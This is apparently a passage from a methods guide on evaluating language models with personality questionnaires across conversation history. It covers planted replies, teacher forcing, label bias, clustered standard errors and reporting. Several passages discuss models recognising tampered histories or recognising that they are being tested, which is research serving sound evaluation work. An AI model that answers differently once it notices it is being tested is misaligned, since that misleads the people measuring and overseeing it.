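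Whether a model identified planted text as foreign was largely separate from whether it moved away from that text. When the planted text was a complete earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from it without identifying it as foreign in 28% of cases, and identified it as foreign but went along with it in 4%. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models identified the text as foreign, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. A planted questionnaire answer such as "4" has almost no style, so it may be hard to identify as foreign. But a model could still return to its usual answer, which would make its history look less influential than it is.

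The testing software can also reveal that a reply was planted. Wang and colleagues found that their tool had inserted hidden tags into some replayed messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially. This is another reason to save the raw requests.

An evaluator who edits a conversation history also needs to replay it unedited, because replaying alone may change the answer. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) includes this control. In a selected set of Qwen3-14B conversations, editing the model's earlier replies changed the outcome relative to an unedited replay. When the researchers edited one turn at a time, only edits at some positions did so. They chose conversations that had already gone badly, so the results don't show how often such edits would change the outcome in typical conversations.

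Armstrong's method of removing a direction from the model's activations isn't a good alternative for routine use, because it requires access to the model's internals and changed some answers even when there was no conversation history.

### Correct replies in place of the model's own

When a task has correct answers, evaluators can replace all the model's earlier replies with correct ones before each new turn, so that an early mistake can't cause a later one. This method is called teacher forcing. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026) used it in *OmniAssistBench* to test models that watch a video and help the user through a task, such as making coffee.

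Scores for the open-source models sometimes improved, but not always clearly. The inserted answers removed the old mistakes but also served as few-shot examples. The models quickly adopted the format of these answers, which were usually shorter than their own. Sun and colleagues' grading penalises unnecessary text, so some of the improvement could have come from brevity rather than better information.

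In *MultiVerse* (2025), a test of conversations about images, models scored much higher when the history contained correct replies instead of their own. The largest gap was 44.64%, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. *MultiVerse* describes the correct history as a form of in-context learning that brings a model's wording closer to the reference answers. A higher score might therefore partly reflect that the model imitated the reference more closely.

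*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) shows more directly that on questions that need long factual answers, models did better after correct replies than with no history. So a score measured with a corrected history isn't an estimate of how the model would answer in a fresh conversation. The paper also reports a correlation of .36 between the quality of a model's own earlier replies and the accuracy of its last one. Some of that correlation may come from the topic, since a model that knows little about a subject will tend to do badly at every turn.

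The method can't be used to evaluate a model's own personality, because no one knows the correct answers. When the model simulates a respondent, evaluators can do the equivalent by supplying a real person's earlier answers. This tests how well the model predicts that person's later answers, but not whether it can realistically complete a whole questionnaire on its own.

### Instructions, labels and saturation

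The instructions should be identical with and without history. In Tosato and colleagues' experiment, the model got the full introduction only once when it could see its history, so the two conditions differed in their instructions as well as their history.

An evaluator can put the full instructions in the system prompt, which is part of the input at every turn in both conditions, or repeat them with every item. Repetition keeps the scale close to the question, but it puts 44 copies of the instructions in the transcript by the end of the Big Five Inventory, which could make the test more obvious. Kang repeated a two-line key to the answer labels in every question and used one chat template for all conditions. He also kept the model's answers in its own turns, because pasting the whole exchange into one message would have changed who appeared to be speaking.

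The labels and the order of the answer options need separate checks. If B means "agree" in every run, a preference for the letter B looks like a preference for agreeing. Reversing the list doesn't separate the two preferences if each letter moves with its text, as in Sandhan and colleagues' experiment. Swapping the letters doesn't show whether the model favours the last option. Kreutner and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B chose an option more than 20 times as often when it was last in the list as when it was first. Two letterings and two orders give four versions of each item, and the evaluator should look at the results for each version before averaging them.

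Saturated answers can hide a carry-over effect, so evaluators should also check for them. Kang's threshold of 0.99 is easy to apply when the model provides probabilities. Repeated sampling is a poor substitute, because a model that gives an option a probability of 74% will still choose it ten times out of ten about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). To be 95% confident that the probability is above 0.99, an evaluator would need about 300 samples, all with the same answer.

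Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the number of runs needed, unless the lower temperature is itself of interest. Lowering it to 0 removes the noise within each question but can exaggerate the differences between questions. For example, if the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise, so the variance triples to 1/4.

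### An experiment with six histories

No published experiment appears to separate all four explanations for carry-over effects: repetition, inference about the respondent, self-consistency and test recognition. Asking the same items after six different histories in a single experiment could largely separate them.

The Big Five Inventory has 16 reverse-keyed items. The evaluator pairs each with an ordinary item for the same trait and splits the pairs into two sets of eight. One set forms the history and the other supplies the target items, and then the sets swap roles. Each target goes in its own copy of the conversation so that one target can't affect another.

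For each history, the evaluator separates the trait score from the tendency to agree with everything, using Meyer and colleagues' formulas. The figures here are invented:

| History | What comes before the target item | Extraversion | Agreement bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the instructions | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Questions without answers | 16 personality items, each followed by the reply "Recorded" | 3.6 | 0.1 |
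| The model's own answers | The same items and the answers it gave | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Reversed answers | The same items, with each answer $x$ changed to $6-x$ | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Another respondent's answers | The original or reversed answers in the user's messages, with "Recorded" as the model's reply | 3.6 original, 2.6 reversed | 0.1 |
| Unrelated questionnaire | 16 items about food on the same scale, nearly all answered 4 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

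Pairing the items keeps the label counts balanced. If the model gave a 4 to every ordinary item and a 2 to every reverse-keyed one, its history contains eight 4s and eight 2s both before and after the reversal. A preference for common labels then can't explain a change in extraversion. Shuffling the history between repetitions also varies which label comes last.

The instructions ask how well each statement describes "the respondent". One line identifies the respondent as the model or, in the fifth condition, as someone else whose form the model has to complete. The model sees this person's form once with the original answers and once with the reversed ones. The difference between its responses to the two versions shows how strongly the answers already on the form influence it, regardless of what it assumes about an unknown person.

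In the invented results, the questions alone raise extraversion by 0.4 points, and the model's own answers add only 0.1. Reversing those answers lowers the score by 1.1 points, so the model follows them. The original answers made little difference only because they were close to what the model would have said anyway. Another respondent's answers change the score by 1.0 points, so there is little reason to think the model also has a separate tendency to stay consistent with itself. The food questionnaire leaves extraversion unchanged but makes the model agree more with everything, which suggests that repetition causes the extra agreement.

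Other patterns would support different conclusions:

| Result | Likely explanation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without answers have as much effect as the model's own answers | Test recognition | A clearer idea of what the questions are about |
| Reversed answers change the trait score but not the agreement bias | Inference or self-consistency | A search for the most similar earlier item |
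| Reversed answers matter much less when they belong to another respondent | Self-consistency | Their position in the user's messages |
| The food questionnaire increases agreement with both kinds of item | Repetition | An inferred respondent who agrees with everything |
| The average stays the same, but scores vary more between repetitions | Inference or self-consistency, building on early answers | Unusual wording or order in some histories |
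| Nothing changes | Little carry-over | Saturation, or too few repetitions |

The reversed answers are the weakest part of the design, because the model may be less influenced by replies that contradict its usual preferences. A large effect would still be convincing, but a small one would be hard to interpret. The placeholder reply "Recorded" could also affect the results, because it is repeated and looks nothing like a rating. One way to check is to list the 16 questions in a single message with no replies. If both versions give the same result, the placeholder probably didn't matter.

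For models that reason before answering, the evaluator should leave the reasoning out of every history. Otherwise, when the evaluator reverses an answer from 4 to 2, the history would still contain the reasoning for 4.

Each repetition takes 256 requests, 32 to produce the model's own answers and 224 to collect the targets. Testing two letterings doubles that. The replies are only one character long, so most of the cost comes from the input.

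### How many answers a run is worth

Ten sequential runs of the Big Five Inventory produce 440 answers, but they contain less information than 440 answers from separate conversations. If a run happens to begin with a few outgoing answers, many of the later ones may also be a little more outgoing, so they partly reflect that chance start.

The within-run correlation, $\rho$, measures how closely answers from the same run move together, after allowing for the fact that some items get higher ratings than others. With $m$ answers per run, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

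$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 43 \times 0.1 = 5.3$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 440 answers give about as much information as $440/5.3 \approx 83$ independent ones. Adding runs is better than adding questions, because at this correlation a run can't give more information than ten independent answers, however many questions it includes.

If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, treating all 440 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09. The correct standard error is $1/\sqrt{83} \approx 0.11$. With only ten runs, the interval should also be based on the wider t-distribution, which makes it about ±0.25. An apparent shift of 0.2 points could therefore easily be chance, even though it would look convincing if the answers were treated as independent.

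Miller recommends clustered standard errors for this kind of problem. He discusses questions that share a passage of text, but a run can be a cluster in the same way. For $n$ answers, his formula comes to almost exactly

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

To get $D_c$, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each answer's score in cluster $c$ and adds up the differences. These differences tend to cancel out if the scores are independent, but add up to a large total, positive or negative, if the scores are high or low together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. When every run contains the same items, an evaluator can get almost the same clustered standard error by averaging each run's scores and dividing the standard deviation of those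 averages by the square root of the number of runs.

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) looked for relations between 66 measures of turns in real conversations and labels such as whether a reply was manipulative. When he treated the turns as independent, 65 relations passed a standard test. Of these, 30 (46.2%) failed once he allowed for the dependence between turns, partly by repeatedly resampling whole conversations.

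Some of those 30 relations may still be real, since the stricter test can also miss real ones. The data came from 202 conversations by four people, one of whom contributed 79% of the turns. In three larger public collections of human conversations, at most 5.3% failed. The effect of dependence therefore varies a lot between datasets, so evaluators have to measure it in their own data.

Ten runs are very few, even after this correction. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against standard errors based on the central limit theorem for samples smaller than a few hundred, and in an evaluation with history, the sample is the ten runs. Under the same assumptions as before, an evaluator would need about 13 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 points from the single-item average, and about 112 for a shift of 0.1. Experiments with three runs can therefore detect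 large effects but are unlikely to detect small ones.

The calculation also depends on whether the score should apply only to these 44 items or to personality items in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population they represent. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain because a different set of questions could have given a different result. Comparing the two conditions item by item reduces this uncertainty, since an item that gets high ratings in both no longer adds noise to the difference.

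NIST recommends mixed models, which can separate variation between questions from inconsistency in answers to the same question. If the questions are asked in sequence, the evaluator can add a term for variation between runs. Software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered and paired standard errors from a table with one row per item, so evaluators have little practical reason to leave them out.

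### Why a higher alpha can be misleading

A correlation between answers makes the average less certain, yet it also makes the questionnaire look more reliable. If the $k$ items of a scale have equal variances and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, Cronbach's alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

For a ten-item scale with an average correlation of 0.1 between items, alpha is $1/1.9 \approx 0.53$, which most psychologists would consider poor. If the correlation rises to 0.4, alpha becomes $4/4.6 \approx 0.87$, which they would consider good. Conversation history could produce this rise even if the trait and the questions stayed the same, because the model adjusts each answer to fit the earlier ones.

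An evaluator can keep conversation history from affecting alpha by calculating it from answers to items asked in separate conversations. The respondents must really differ, as different models or personas do, because repeated runs of one model would give an alpha close to zero however good the scale is. The evaluator can then recalculate alpha with the same respondents answering all the items in one conversation. If alpha rises, the increase measures how much history made the answers more consistent with each other, and it shouldn't count as evidence for the scale.

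### What current guidance covers

Public guidance on testing models has grown quickly in 2026, but it concentrates on what models can do. NIST published a draft on automated tests in January, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until the end of March. It published the statistical report in February. The International Network's guide builds on the January draft and excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A personality questionnaire is closer to a propensity evaluation than to a test of ability. The guide also excludes the interpretation of results, so evaluators have to adapt its general principles themselves.

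Laboratories and academic groups publish multi-turn results, mostly about how well models follow a conversation. Ye and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, tested 22 model configurations on 209 long dialogues. GPT-5.5 came first overall but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. Such a score can indicate that a model loses track of a conversation, but it doesn't measure whether the model describes itself differently after 40 questions.

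In their study of planted replies, Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ask developers to measure whether their models recognise tampered histories. They also recommend reporting recognition and resistance separately. These results would help questionnaire evaluators judge whether planted answers are a fair test of a particular model.

### Reporting checklist

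- What the score should describe: isolated answers, ordinary use or answers during the test
- The exact model version, date, temperature and reasoning setting
- The presentation, and a single-item baseline for the same items
- One complete prompt from the beginning of a run and one from the end, including the system prompt
- The number of runs, what varied between them, and the question orders
- Who wrote each earlier answer, and whether an unedited replay gave the same result
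- Results for each order and answer labelling, as well as the average
- Raw answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items, with the number of invalid replies
- The share of near-certain answers, or a note that probabilities weren't available
- Standard errors clustered by run, with the within-run correlation
- Cronbach's alpha from single-item answers, with the respondents it compares
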